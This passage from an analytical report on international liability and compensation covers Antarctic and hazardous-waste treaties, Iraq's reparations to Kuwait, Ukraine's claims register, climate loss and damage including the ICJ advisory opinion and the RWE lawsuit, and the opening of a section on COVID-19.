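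The seabed judges tentatively said that possible claimants included the Authority, mining companies, other users of the sea and coastal states. No provision explicitly lets the Authority sue for damage to the seabed, but the judges thought the right might be implied because the Authority acts on behalf of mankind. They added that every member state might be able to claim, since the duty to protect the area is owed to all of them.

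The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility support that last idea. They let any state object to the breach of a duty owed to the whole international community and demand reparation for those the duty protects. But such a claim requires a breach, so it does not help when everyone took due care.

A court would then have to value the harm in money. In 2018 the International Court of Justice awarded Costa Rica $120,000 for the loss of environmental goods and services after Nicaragua dug channels through a protected wetland. The area was small and had a clear owner, but the court had no market price to go by and made an overall estimate. Making such an estimate would be far harder for an ecosystem that scientists have barely studied.

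Annex VI avoids both difficulties by basing liability on the cost of a clean-up instead of the value of the damage. The operator owes that cost to whichever country did the work, or to the fund if none did. As a result, the operator pays nothing for damage that cannot be repaired. The Basel Protocol is similarly limited outside national territory, where it covers injuries, property damage and preventive measures, but not the cost of restoring the environment.

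### Why governments have not ratified

| Agreement | Adopted | Approvals needed | Approvals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugano Convention | 1993 | 3 | 0 |
| Basel Protocol | 1999 | 20 | 12 |
| Annex VI (Antarctica) | 2005 | All 28 eligible states | 19, with Japan to follow |
| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol | 2010 | 40 | 55 |

Some of the difference comes from the rules for when each agreement takes effect. Counting Colombia, Czechia and Türkiye, 22 states have approved Annex VI, which would be enough under the Basel Protocol's rule. But Annex VI needs every state's approval, which gives each state a veto and the others a reason to wait.

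Cost plausibly explains countries' reluctance to ratify the Basel Protocol, whose burden would fall on those that export a lot of waste. It explains much less about the Antarctic Annex. A $16.6 million cap is trivial for the United States or China, and a private tour company would have to pay before the government did. Only one Antarctic activity, the national expedition, went through Japan's official approval process in 2024–25, yet Japan took 21 years to accept the Annex. Its environment minister told parliament that the government had been watching whether other countries would ratify.

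Japan probably acted in the end out of embarrassment. It was due to host the treaty's annual meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, and in *南極環境保護議定書附属書VI*, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that the country should join early to show its commitment as an original signatory. The ministry also pointed out that Japan could recover its costs if it cleaned up after somebody else. This supports Ferrada and Caldera's view that Antarctica is a low priority for many governments.

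Uncertain exposure probably did more damage to the Lugano Convention. It covered a wide range of industries with no cap on liability, so finance ministries had little idea what they were agreeing to. But the Basel Protocol had caps and still failed.

Insurers' reluctance is an obstacle, but governments can overstate it. Annex VI's caps for ships copy the limits in a general shipping treaty from 1996, and shipowners already insure against claims of that size. Governments have since raised the shipping limits by 51% without changing the Annex. The remaining doubts are more technical. For example, the *Working Paper on Liability for Environmental Emergencies in Antarctic Waters* (2023), from the maritime lawyers' association Comité Maritime International, asks whether the general limits on shipowners' liability also apply to claims under the Annex. Seabed mining, which has no accident record,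 is harder to insure.

The preference for national law has the best evidence behind it, because the only one of the four agreements in force is the one that leaves most decisions to national law. India passed an Antarctic law in 2022 without approving the Annex. China adopted one on 6 November 2026, with its own permits and penalties, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on Antarctic activities and environmental protection* (2026). Such laws can improve safety, but they don't guarantee that a foreign government that cleans up a spill will be repaid. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Germany have passed laws to implement the Annex but suspended them until it takes effect.

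The last explanation is that no accident has forced governments to act. Oil spills off France and Spain led to larger compensation funds. But when the cruise ship *Explorer* sank near the Antarctic Peninsula in 2007, everyone survived, and only two more countries approved Annex VI in the next three years.

A much worse accident happened under the hazardous waste treaty. In August 2006 the tanker *Probo Koala*, chartered by the trading company Trafigura, unloaded about 500 tonnes of toxic waste in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, and a local contractor dumped it around the city. The Ivorian authorities attributed at least 15 deaths to the waste, and more than 100,000 people sought medical help. Trafigura denied liability but paid the government about $198 million in 2007, while two of its executives were in an Ivorian jail. In 2009 it paid £30 million to settle a case that about 30,000 people had brought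 in London.

If the Basel Protocol had applied, liability for a shipment of that size could have been capped at as little as 6 million SDR, or about $8 million, unless the victims could prove fault. Without the protocol, Trafigura paid roughly 30 times as much, in large part because executives had been jailed and an English court could hear the case. Victims of a future shipment may not have either advantage.

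None of the large waste exporters ratified the Protocol in response to the disaster. After the spills off their coasts, France and Spain could press for a bigger fund and make their own oil importers contribute to it. Côte d'Ivoire had no comparable power over the countries that export waste, and it has not joined the Protocol either.

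## Iraq's reparations for the invasion of Kuwait

Côte d'Ivoire could not make other countries pay for the waste in Abidjan, but Kuwait had the support of the UN Security Council. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out about seven months later. Iraq paid $52.4 billion in compensation over the next three decades, roughly fifty times what the oil pollution funds have paid since 1978.

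In *Resolution 687* (1991), the UN Security Council affirmed that Iraq was liable for any direct loss from the invasion, including environmental damage, and decided to create a fund to pay for it. No treaty had settled these terms in advance. Iraq accepted the resolution, which was a condition of a formal ceasefire. Iraq's liability rested on state responsibility for an obvious breach, so claimants never had to prove that Iraq was at fault.

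The Security Council then set up the UN Compensation Commission. The Commission's Governing Council, which had the same members as the Security Council, wrote the rules, and 19 panels of lawyers, accountants, engineers and other experts reviewed the claims. Claimants filed about 2.7 million of them, seeking $352 billion in total. The final report, attached to Gaffey's *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022), shows how the Commission distributed the money.

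| Category | Claimants | Successful claims | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 852,499 | $3.15 billion |
| B | People seriously injured, or with a close relative injured or killed | 3,935 | $13 million |
| C | People with losses up to $100,000 | 672,519 | $5.19 billion |
| D | People with larger losses | 10,673 | $3.52 billion |
| E | Companies | 3,703 | $26.42 billion |
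| F | Governments and international organisations | 290 | $14.09 billion |

### How to decide 2.7 million claims

A court that spent one day on each claim would have needed thousands of years. The Commission finished in about 14 years, in 2005, mainly because it did not examine most of the claims closely.

The UN Compensation Commission paid people who had fled a fixed sum, normally $2,500 for an individual and $5,000 for a family. They had to show only that they had left during the occupation, not how much money they had lost by leaving. Staff could check this by computer, matching names against evacuation lists, border records and similar documents.

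Where records were incomplete, the UN Compensation Commission used sampling. For example, if a government submitted 40,000 claims that matched no record, staff might read 400 files chosen at random and find good evidence in 380, or 95%. The true share among all 40,000 would then very likely be between 93% and 97%. Paying every claimant $2,500 would cost $100 million, of which about $5 million would go to people with weak claims. Reading every file could save most of that $5 million, but at two hours a file it would take about 45 lawyers a year, while the other claimants waited.

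Losses in category C varied too much for a single fixed sum. For items such as household goods, the Commission used statistical models to compare each claim with those of people in similar circumstances, so that staff could concentrate on unusual claims. The Commission reviewed the larger claims in categories D, E and F individually, but once a panel had settled a legal question or a valuation method, it applied that decision to later claims.

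These shortcuts caused some errors. Gaffey reports that an investigation found about $83 million in duplicate and excessive awards, mostly in categories A and C. That is about 1% of what those categories received, and the Commission eventually wrote off $30 million of the $83 million. The Commission spent $426 million on administration over 31 years, or 0.8% of the awards.

The process was less fair to Iraq than a trial would have been. Iraq could comment on the issues in the larger claims and sometimes argue its case at a hearing, but nobody could appeal. Iraq's acceptance of liability made these limits easier to defend, since the remaining disputes were about whether the invasion had directly caused a loss and how much the loss was worth. The panels were not generous to claimants, though, and awarded 15% of what they had asked for.

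### People before companies

The fund never had enough money to pay everyone at once, so the Governing Council put individuals first and large companies and governments last. Each successful claimant in categories A, B and C got up to $2,500 before any company or government got anything. The injured and bereaved had been paid in full by the end of 1996, and nearly everyone else in the three categories by September 2000.

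Many of the first recipients were migrant workers from poor countries. Claimants in India received about $1 billion in total, and the totals for Bangladesh and Sri Lanka were more than $300 million each. Their governments had to submit the claims and pass on the money, and could keep up to 1.5% of these payments as a fee. UN agencies filed claims for some people who had no government to do it, including many Palestinians.

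The Commission paid no interest, which mattered little to a worker who got $2,500 in the mid-1990s but a great deal to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation. The corporation had the largest award, $14.7 billion, and received the last instalment in January 2022, when a dollar bought about half of what it had in 1991.

### Oil fires and damaged coasts

As Iraqi forces retreated, they set fire to about 700 oil wells, which burned for nearly ten months. Iraq had also released oil into the Persian Gulf. Twelve governments submitted 168 environmental claims for about $85 billion. Six of the governments were outside the region and wanted to recover the cost of helping, mainly with the fires.

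The rules on causation favoured the claimants. Iraq was liable for damage from military operations by either side, so it could owe money for desert that coalition vehicles had torn up. Distinguishing war damage from other damage was harder, because the Gulf had suffered earlier oil spills and few scientists had measured the condition of its coasts or deserts before the invasion.

The Commission paid for research first, awarding about $243 million in 2001, mostly for monitoring and assessing the damage. Governments used some of the results as evidence for their later claims. The panel rejected or reduced claims when it could not attribute the damage to the war. Iran, for example, had complained of soot and oily rain, but received only $55 million for all its government claims, environmental or otherwise.

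The Commission also compensated governments for natural resources that had no market price, which the oil treaties do not do. One method was to calculate how much new or better-protected habitat would make up for the loss. If 100 hectares of salt marsh function at half their normal level for 20 years, the loss is 1,000 hectare-years. Creating 50 hectares of healthy marsh for 20 years would replace it, so the compensation is the cost of doing that. Real calculations also give less weight to benefits that arrive later. Saudi Arabia received $46 million for shoreline reserves on broadly this basis, as did Jordan, which received $161 million for rangeland that refugees' livestock had overgrazed.

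The method doesn't require deciding what a bird or a marsh is worth, but someone still has to judge how badly the old marsh was damaged and how well the new one will work. It also fails if nothing comparable can be created.

The Commission awarded $5.3 billion for 109 environmental claims, about 6% of what governments had sought. Of this, $4.3 billion was for restoration that had not yet started. At Iraq's request, the Commission set up a programme in 2005 in which independent reviewers checked both the spending and the technical work. The Commission closed the programme in 2013 and then relied on the governments' written assurances and annual reports. Some projects were still unfinished in 2022, so the governments now report to the Security Council.

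### Why Iraq paid

Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council was unusually united. Twelve members voted for the resolution, one voted against and two abstained (UN, 1991). None of the five permanent members used its veto. The Governing Council later took all 277 of its decisions by consensus.

Even so, little money came in at first. The Council had imposed sanctions on Iraq's oil exports. It offered to let Iraq sell some oil if the UN controlled the proceeds, but Iraq refused until 1996. The fund's early income included Iraqi oil money frozen in other countries. Once sales resumed, buyers paid into a UN account, and 30% went to compensation before Iraq could spend anything. In 2000 the Council reduced the share to 25%.

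After the 2003 invasion removed Saddam Hussein's government, the Council cut the share to 5%. On exports of $80 billion a year, that is $4 billion, compared with $24 billion at 30%. Iraq asked for a pause while it was fighting the Islamic State, and the Commission, with Kuwait's support, suspended payments from 2015 to 2017. Payments resumed in 2018 at 0.5% and rose to 3%.

These later payments are the more encouraging part of the record. Iraqi governments that had nothing to do with the invasion kept paying after the UN had stopped handling the country's oil sales. The Council's resolutions still legally obliged them to pay, and Iraq could not fully recover its normal standing at the UN until it had done so. The lower rate and the pause must have helped too, since it's hard to imagine an elected government handing over 30% of its oil revenue for long.

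### Iraqis paid for a war they did not choose

Iraqis could not vote Saddam Hussein out, and those who rebelled in 1991 died in large numbers. Iraqis then lived under sanctions that left many short of food and medicine, while nearly a third of the permitted oil revenue was paid abroad as reparations. The full $52.4 billion comes to about $2,100 for each of the roughly 25 million people in Iraq in 2003. By the last payment, most Iraqis had been born after the invasion.

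The usual reply is that the victims didn't choose the war either, and would have borne the loss if Iraq had not paid. I find no good answer to this in the case of a Bangladeshi labourer who fled Kuwait with nothing.

The argument is much weaker for Kuwait's government and its oil company, because Kuwait was richer than Iraq. Awards in categories A to D came to about $12 billion. If the Council had made only those awards, every individual would still have received their award, and Iraq would have paid less than a quarter of what it did.

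International law does little to protect a population from the effects of reparations. An earlier draft of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility would have barred reparations from depriving a population of its means of subsistence, but the Commission dropped that limit from the final text of 2001. The Security Council required the levy to take the Iraqi people's needs into account, but left the rate at 30% for nine years.

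### Ukraine's register and claims commission

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 has led to a similar scheme, but without a Security Council resolution, because Russia can veto one. The UN General Assembly recommended a register of damage in November 2022, but the Assembly cannot make Russia pay. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, set up the register in The Hague, and it opened for claims in April 2024.

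Ukrainians can file their own claims through a government app instead of relying on their government to submit them. The Register of Damage for Ukraine now accepts every planned type of claim, including for environmental damage (Council of Europe, *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims*, 2026). By the end of September 2026 it had received 195,000 claims and accepted about a third of them for inclusion (УНН, *Міжнародний Реєстр збитків відкрив для подання всі 43 категорії заяв*, 2026). The total had reached 210,000 by late November, according to Cunningham's *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (2026).

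That is an increase of about 2,000 a week. LB.ua's *Уже подано 200 тисяч заяв а очікуються мільйони* (2026) reports that officials expect millions of claims, but at this pace the register would take more than seven years to reach its first million.

The register only records claims. A separate commission, which states agreed to create in December 2025, will decide them. Its design closely follows that of the commission for Iraq. Under the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), panels of three experts will recommend awards for damage since 24 February 2022, and a council of member states will approve them or send them back.

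The convention needs ratification by 25 signatories that together account for at least half of the register's 2025 budget. By 1 October 2026, ten had ratified it and about ten more countries had told Ukraine they planned to do so soon, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026).

### Who would pay Ukraine's claimants

Under the convention, Russia is expected to fund the awards, and no other member has to. A Ukrainian with an award cannot enforce it in a member's courts unless that country's law expressly allows it. A compensation fund may follow, but the convention does not create one.

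The sums are also larger than in Iraq's case. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine opens international register of damage for Russian aggression* cites an assessment by the World Bank and its partners that put direct damage at $195 billion by the end of 2025 and reconstruction over the following decade at $588 billion. Iraq's total reparations would cover about a quarter of the direct damage.

The most obvious source of money is the Russian state assets that Western governments froze in 2022. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, cited estimates of €260–280 billion, according to Polskie Radio. That is roughly $300 billion, which would cover the direct damage but only about half of the reconstruction.

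Freezing Russia's assets is easier to justify than spending them. State immunity generally protects a central bank's reserves from seizure by foreign courts. International law allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make a state meet its obligations. But countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and money that claimants have spent cannot be returned. The Security Council could override such objections for Iraq, whereas each government holding Russian assets would have to take the legal risk itself, along with the risk of Russian retaliation.

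Lenders to Ukraine may also draw on the same assets for repayment. The G7 countries have lent Ukraine money that they expect to recover from the interest the assets earn. In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of lending it the frozen assets. Ukraine would have to repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations, and the EU reserved the right to use the assets for repayment. Repaying these loans from the assets or their interest would leave less money for people with awards.

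A levy on oil worked in Iraq's case, but a similar levy on Russian oil would need the cooperation of its buyers. The largest, China and India, have not signed the convention.

The remaining option is a settlement, perhaps in return for lifting sanctions or releasing the assets. The convention lets Russia join if it agrees to pay the awards "or some other amount agreed to by Ukraine", so it could negotiate a discount, as the Soviet Union did over Cosmos 954. But Russia would also have to accept responsibility for its aggression, whereas the Soviet Union paid Canada without admitting liability.

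## Climate change in the courts and in the loss and damage fund

Kuwait and Ukraine could each name the state that attacked them, but every country has contributed to climate change, and it harms nearly all of them. The causes are unusually well recorded, and researchers can estimate how much carbon dioxide each country and many large companies have released since the nineteenth century. Even so, the fund that governments created for the victims had paid them nothing by September 2026.

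### Support without liability

In 1991, before any climate treaty existed, Vanuatu proposed on behalf of small island states that industrialised countries pay into an insurance pool for land lost to rising seas. Half of each country's contribution would have depended on its economic output and half on its carbon dioxide emissions. The island states borrowed the idea from the Brussels convention on nuclear accidents. The industrialised countries did not take up the proposal.

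The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers harm from climate change, which negotiators call loss and damage. Under Article 8, countries "should" improve their support for victims on a "cooperative and facilitative basis". The United States and other large emitters wanted to ensure that this would never create an obligation to pay, so the decision adopting the Agreement specifies that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Several states, however, declared when they joined the climate treaties that the ordinary law of state responsibility still applied.

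Governments agreed in 2022 to create a loss and damage fund, and they set it up a year later. Contributions are voluntary, and no formula determines how much each country should give.

| The fund's money in 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Pledged by September | $822 million |
| Available on 7 July | $474 million |
| Promised in signed agreements but not received by 7 July | $128 million |
| Pledged without a signed agreement by 7 July | $197 million |
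| Set aside for the first grants | $342 million |
| Requested by developing countries | $2.8 billion |
| Paid to developing countries by 22 September | Nothing |

*Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) takes the July figures from the World Bank, which holds the fund's money. The fund's planners warned that it could run out of capital by the end of 2027, but developed countries rejected a pledging conference in 2026. The first four requests to reach the board, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, totaled $77.4 million, according to Third World Network.

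The fund's first emergency came in August 2026, when an avalanche of rock and ice in the Himalayas set off floods that killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal. The government asked for $20 million, the most the fund allows for one project. Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) compares this with Nepal's estimate of $2.7 billion in damage and economic losses. The board set the money aside on 22 October at its first extraordinary meeting, according to *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Fill The Fund. SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026) reports that countries hit by disasters were still waiting for support at the end of November.

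A widely used estimate by the economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino is that developing countries will lose $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030, even after adapting as far as they can. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about growth and adaptation. But the money pledged to the fund so far would cover only about one day of losses at the low end of that range.

A compulsory levy like the one on oil importers could raise far more. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, so a levy of 8 cents a tonne would raise $3 billion, enough to meet every request the fund has received. Covering $290 billion would take about $7.60 a tonne, or a little over $3 on a barrel of oil. That is a hundred times what importers would pay per barrel for the largest oil spill payout, but less than the price of oil often changes in a week.

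One advantage of the voluntary fund over a lawsuit is that Nepal did not have to show which countries had caused the flood, or that any of them had broken the law. But because nobody owed Nepal anything, it could not insist on more than $20 million.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

Law students from the Pacific islands began a campaign in 2019 to bring the question of responsibility to the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu took it up, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the court what states must do about greenhouse gases and what follows if they fail. All 15 judges agreed on the answer, which the court gave on 23 July 2025 and which appears in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The opinion is not binding, but it gives the court's view of laws that already bind states.

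The United States, Britain and China had argued that the climate treaties were the only law on the subject, according to *ICJ* (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2025). If so, the sentence ruling out liability under Article 8 would have ended the matter. The judges disagreed, reading that sentence to mean only that Article 8 itself creates no claim. They found no sign that governments had meant to give up claims under the general law of state responsibility, and they cited the declarations some states made on joining as evidence that they had not. A country that pays into the fund can therefore still owe reparation.

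The main duty the court applied is the no-harm rule, which it traced to the Trail smelter case. The court rejected the argument that the rule cannot apply when harm comes from the combined emissions of many countries. A state must assess how its emissions add to everyone else's, even if its own would be harmless alone.

The standard is still due diligence, so a state does not break the law merely because the planet warms. The court called for regulation designed to cut emissions deeply and rapidly. It expects more of rich countries than of poor ones, and more of any country as it grows richer.

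Most emissions come from power stations, vehicles and factories that the state does not own, so the court treated the failure to regulate them as the state's own act. A government could be responsible for letting a coal company emit without limit, and also for licensing new oil fields or subsidising fuel. The judges stressed that the unlawful act is the breach of duty, not the emission of greenhouse gases in itself.

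States owe these duties to all other states because everyone has an interest in the atmosphere. Mongolia could therefore demand that Australia stop a breach even if Mongolia had suffered nothing from it, but it could seek compensation only for the states that the breach had harmed.

An injured state would also have to prove causation. The court required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. The judges accepted neither some governments' argument that this was impossible to prove for climate change nor others' argument that courts should presume it. They separated the question of whether climate change caused a particular event or trend from the question of how far a particular state caused the damage. They thought courts could often use science to answer the first, while the second depends on the evidence in each case. If a claimant proves the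 link but not the exact size of its loss, a court may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum.

### What the court left undecided

The court did not name any state that had broken the law or calculate any compensation. It also did not decide when the duty to prevent climate change began, and that date could change what a large emitter owes by many billions of dollars.

The court also left open how to divide a loss among several responsible states. An injured state may claim against any one of them without involving the rest. But the judges cited their 2022 ruling on Uganda's war in Congo, in which they had noted that a court should sometimes allocate only part of an injury to each party that contributed. This points towards separate shares rather than joint and several liability, under which one state could owe the whole loss, a far greater threat to the United States or China.

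The claimant would then need a court that could hear the case. The United States, China and Russia, which together emit nearly half of the world's carbon dioxide, do not accept the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction. The climate treaties allow one country to sue another only if both have separately agreed to such lawsuits, and very few have. An island state might be able to sue some European governments, but the three large emitters could refuse to appear.

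In May 2026 the UN General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the states that voted against it. The resolution calls on states to comply with their duties and acknowledges that a breach may require full reparation (Climate Rights International's *UN*, 2026). But it also requires the Secretary-General to write his follow-up report "without implying any determination of responsibility". Vanuatu itself assured the Assembly that the text did not assign responsibility to anyone (United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*). The report is due in 2027, and the Assembly will return to the subject in 2028 (IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change*).

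An early draft would have created an international register of climate damage, much like Ukraine's register of war damage. The United States, China, the European Union, Japan and several oil producers objected that the court had not called for one, according to a news agency report carried by PINA, and Vanuatu's side dropped the proposal. The objections are more revealing than the vote, because the EU helped set up Ukraine's register, where Russia would pay, but opposed even listing losses that Europeans might one day be asked to pay for.

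The opinion has had more effect on national courts. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that some have cited it, including one that ruled the Dutch government had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. That case was about what a government owes its own residents. No state appears to have sued another for climate damage so far.

### A Peruvian farmer sues a German power company

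A private claim deals more directly with the question of who pays. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below Lake Palcacocha. Meltwater from a shrinking glacier has greatly enlarged the lake. If enough ice or rock fell into it, a wave could overtop the dams and flood the city. A flood from the lake killed at least 1,800 people in 1941.

In 2015 Lliuya sued RWE, one of Europe's largest electricity companies, in its home city of Essen. His house had not flooded, so he relied on a German rule that lets owners demand the removal of a threat to their property. A 2014 study by Richard Heede had traced 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to RWE. Lliuya therefore asked the company to pay the same share of the cost of making the lake safe, which was roughly €17,000 of about $4 million.

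The Essen court dismissed the case because it found no direct causal link between a single company's emissions and the lake. An appeal court in Hamm thought the claim was legally possible and ordered evidence to be gathered. Its judges travelled to Huaraz with their experts in 2022.

Lliuya lost on 28 May 2025. The court's experts estimated about a 1% chance that a flood would reach his house in the next 30 years. They also expected any water that got there to be too shallow and slow to endanger the building. The court concluded that the threat was not serious enough to support a claim. Lliuya's lawyers had argued that the experts relied too much on past events and gave too little weight to how warming loosens rock and ice above the lake.

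But the Hamm judges accepted the principle behind the lawsuit, that a large emitter could be made to pay for protection against climate damage in proportion to its share of emissions. The distance between Germany and Peru did not matter, and neither did RWE's permits to run its plants, since a permit from the German state does not oblige a Peruvian to put up with the consequences. The court also thought a company in RWE's position could have foreseen the danger from about the mid-1960s.

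These findings are persuasive rather than binding, because the claim failed for another reason. The court never had to decide whether RWE's emissions had increased the danger, though there was evidence that human emissions in general had. *Increased outburst flood hazard from Lake Palcacocha due to human-induced glacier retreat* (Stuart-Smith et al., 2021) found that natural variation could not explain the glacier's retreat.

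Even if Lliuya had won, the lawsuit would have been an impractical way to raise money. The courts took almost ten years to decide a claim for €17,000, and he would have needed more than 200 defendants, each with a share of emissions as large as RWE's, to cover the whole project. The lawsuit makes more sense as a test case. In December 2025 a Swiss court agreed to hear a similar claim by four residents of an Indonesian island against the cement company Holcim.

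### How scientists attribute a disaster to warming

Attribution science estimates how far climate change altered the probability or severity of an event. Researchers use climate models to simulate the weather many times, both in today's climate and in one without human emissions, and count how often the event occurs in each. Myles Allen, a British physicist, suggested in 2003 that attribution science could help courts settle liability.

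Call the probability of the event in today's climate *P1* and its probability without human emissions *P0*. The fraction of attributable risk is:

1 − *P0*/*P1*

Suppose a certain level of flooding in a river town once had a 1% chance each year, and warming has raised the chance to 4%. The fraction of the risk attributable to warming is 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 75%. Over a very long period in today's climate, about three in four such floods would be extra ones, but nobody can tell whether any particular flood was one of them.

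Many civil courts ask whether the defendant's act more likely than not caused the harm. A court that applied this test to the fraction of the risk attributable to warming would require it to exceed 50%, meaning that warming had more than doubled the risk. The town, with a fraction of 75%, would recover its whole loss. A second town, whose yearly risk had risen from 2% to 3%, would have a fraction of 33% and get nothing. A proportional rule would treat the towns more sensibly by awarding the first 75% of its loss and the second 33%.

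The fraction also depends on how researchers define the event. Warming might deepen a flood from 1.9 metres to 2.1. If a town's flood wall is 2 metres high, the extra 20 centimetres cause almost all the damage. Researchers who analyse total rainfall instead could easily miss this.

The results are most reliable for heatwaves and less so for local storms and floods. They also require long weather records, which many poor countries lack, so the victims with the strongest moral case may have weaker evidence than other claimants.

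A single emitter's contribution is much smaller. If the risk rises roughly in line with emissions, an emitter with a share *s* accounts for about *s* times the attributable fraction. RWE's share is 0.47%, so it accounts for about 0.0047 × 0.75, or 0.35%, of the risk. Without RWE, the first town's yearly chance of a flood would be about 3.986% instead of 4%. No court could find that the flood would more likely than not have been avoided without RWE, and the same is true of nearly every other emitter. Each would escape liability, although together they had quadrupled the risk. The Hamm court's principle matters because liability in proportion to emissions avoids that result.

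### Trillions of dollars from one company's oil

In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin went further and estimated the economic losses that individual companies had caused through extreme heat. They counted the emissions from each company's operations and from the products it sold. They then ran a simple climate model with and without those emissions to work out how much hotter each company had made the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they used past data on heat and economic growth to convert the extra heat into lost income.

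"Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability" estimated that emissions linked to Chevron very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from 1991 to 2020. The central estimate for all 111 companies studied was $28 trillion. The tropics, which have emitted relatively little, suffered the most.

The last step is the weakest because, although physicists understand well how emissions raise temperatures, economists disagree about whether a hot year permanently reduces a country's income or only delays some of its growth. The range for Chevron reflects part of that uncertainty. In December 2025 *Nature*, which had published Callahan and Mankin's work, retracted a different, widely cited estimate of climate losses after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted it. A judge should be wary of any single model of this kind, though the retraction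 does not invalidate Callahan and Mankin's results.

The estimates also cover whole economies, so a farmer in Ghana would still have to show what heat had done to her own harvest. Even the lowest figure for Chevron is more than twice what the company was worth in 2025, so the judgment-proof problem would apply. If courts awarded anything like these sums, the first claimants might be paid, but the rest would have to share whatever assets remained after the company went bankrupt.

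Oil companies reply that their products made the world, including the victims of climate change, much richer. That is true, and a legislature deciding how much oil the world should use ought to consider it. But courts do not normally let a factory subtract its customers' benefits from the damages it owes its neighbours. The companies' argument is stronger when the claimant was also a customer, as when a country that suffers from warming has also burned a lot of cheap fuel.

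Several parties can also be responsible for the same tonne of carbon dioxide. When a German driver burns Chevron's petrol, a court could attribute the emissions to the driver, to Chevron, or to Germany for failing to regulate them. If different courts ordered each of them to pay for the full loss, victims could recover it three times. A workable scheme would have to make one party liable, as the nuclear and oil spill treaties do.

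### Dividing a loss by share of emissions

The simplest way to divide liability between states is to multiply the attributable loss by each state's share of past emissions. The table does this for a loss of $100 billion, using rounded shares of fossil-fuel carbon dioxide emissions up to 2023, based on Global Carbon Project data.

| | Counting all emissions since 1850 | Counting emissions since 1990 |
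|---|---|---|
| United States | $24 billion | $18 billion |
| China | $15 billion | $22 billion |
| India | $3.5 billion | $5.2 billion |
| United Kingdom | $4.4 billion | $1.7 billion |

Changing the start date alone cuts Britain's bill by about 60% and makes China the largest payer instead of the United States. Including deforestation would add to the bills of countries such as Brazil and Indonesia. None of these choices is purely scientific, and every government can predict which options would benefit it.

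One objection to an early start date is that nobody in 1880 knew that coal would warm the planet. This is a strong argument against blame, because under a due diligence standard a state cannot have neglected a danger that no one had identified. It is weaker against strict liability, and those early emissions helped to build wealth that Britain still has. Ignorance is also no excuse for emissions since 1990, when the UN's climate science panel published its first report, and these make up more than half of all carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels.

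A start date of 1990 is also unfair, because it leaves out most of what the early industrial countries emitted while charging countries such as India for using the same fuels to escape poverty. One compromise would be to count all emissions but give less weight to those before 1990. Another would be to exempt a basic allowance for each person, which would greatly reduce India's bill and barely change America's.

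Trade also complicates the shares. When a Chinese mill makes steel for a British buyer, the usual accounts assign the emissions to China. If they assigned emissions to the country that consumes the goods instead, China's recent emissions would be around a tenth lower and Britain's more than a third higher. Charging the producing country makes practical sense because only China can regulate a Chinese mill, and the court's due diligence standard also applies to activities within a state's jurisdiction or control. But British buyers got the steel, and their government could have taxed its carbon at the border. Splitting such emissions equally between the two countries would be defensible, and would change the bills much less than moving the start date does.

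A more basic problem is that the International Court of Justice made states liable only for damage caused by a breach, not for all their emissions. Suppose a flood does $1 billion in damage, warming accounts for 75% of the risk, and a state produced 5% of all emissions. Under strict liability, the state would owe $37.5 million. Now suppose a careful government in its position would still have allowed two-thirds of those emissions. Only the remaining third is wrongful, so under state responsibility the state would owe $12.5 million. Deciding what a careful government would have done since 1990 in each of nearly 200 countries would be much harder than measuring emissions.

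A New York law enacted in December 2024 seeks $75 billion over 25 years from the largest fossil fuel companies to help pay for protecting the state against climate damage. The companies are strictly liable, and each pays according to its share of emissions since 2000. The legislature set the start date, the formula and the total, so judges do not have to. The federal government sued in 2025 to block the law.

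## COVID-19 and liability for pandemics

COVID-19 spread from Wuhan, in China's Hubei province, to almost every country in early 2020, but nobody has established how it began. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, and the International Monetary Fund forecast $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. China has paid no compensation, and no treaty specifically requires a country to pay for a disease that spreads from its territory.

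### A duty to warn, but no duty to pay

The main treaty on the spread of disease is the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China concealed the early months of the SARS epidemic. A state must assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours. If the outbreak might become an international emergency, the state must notify WHO within another 24 hours and then keep sharing what it knows. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source and asks about it, the state has 24 hours to give a first reply.

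The International Health Regulations have no clause on compensation. A state that broke them could still owe reparation under the general law of state responsibility, but arbitration requires that state's consent. No state appears to have made a formal claim over COVID-19.

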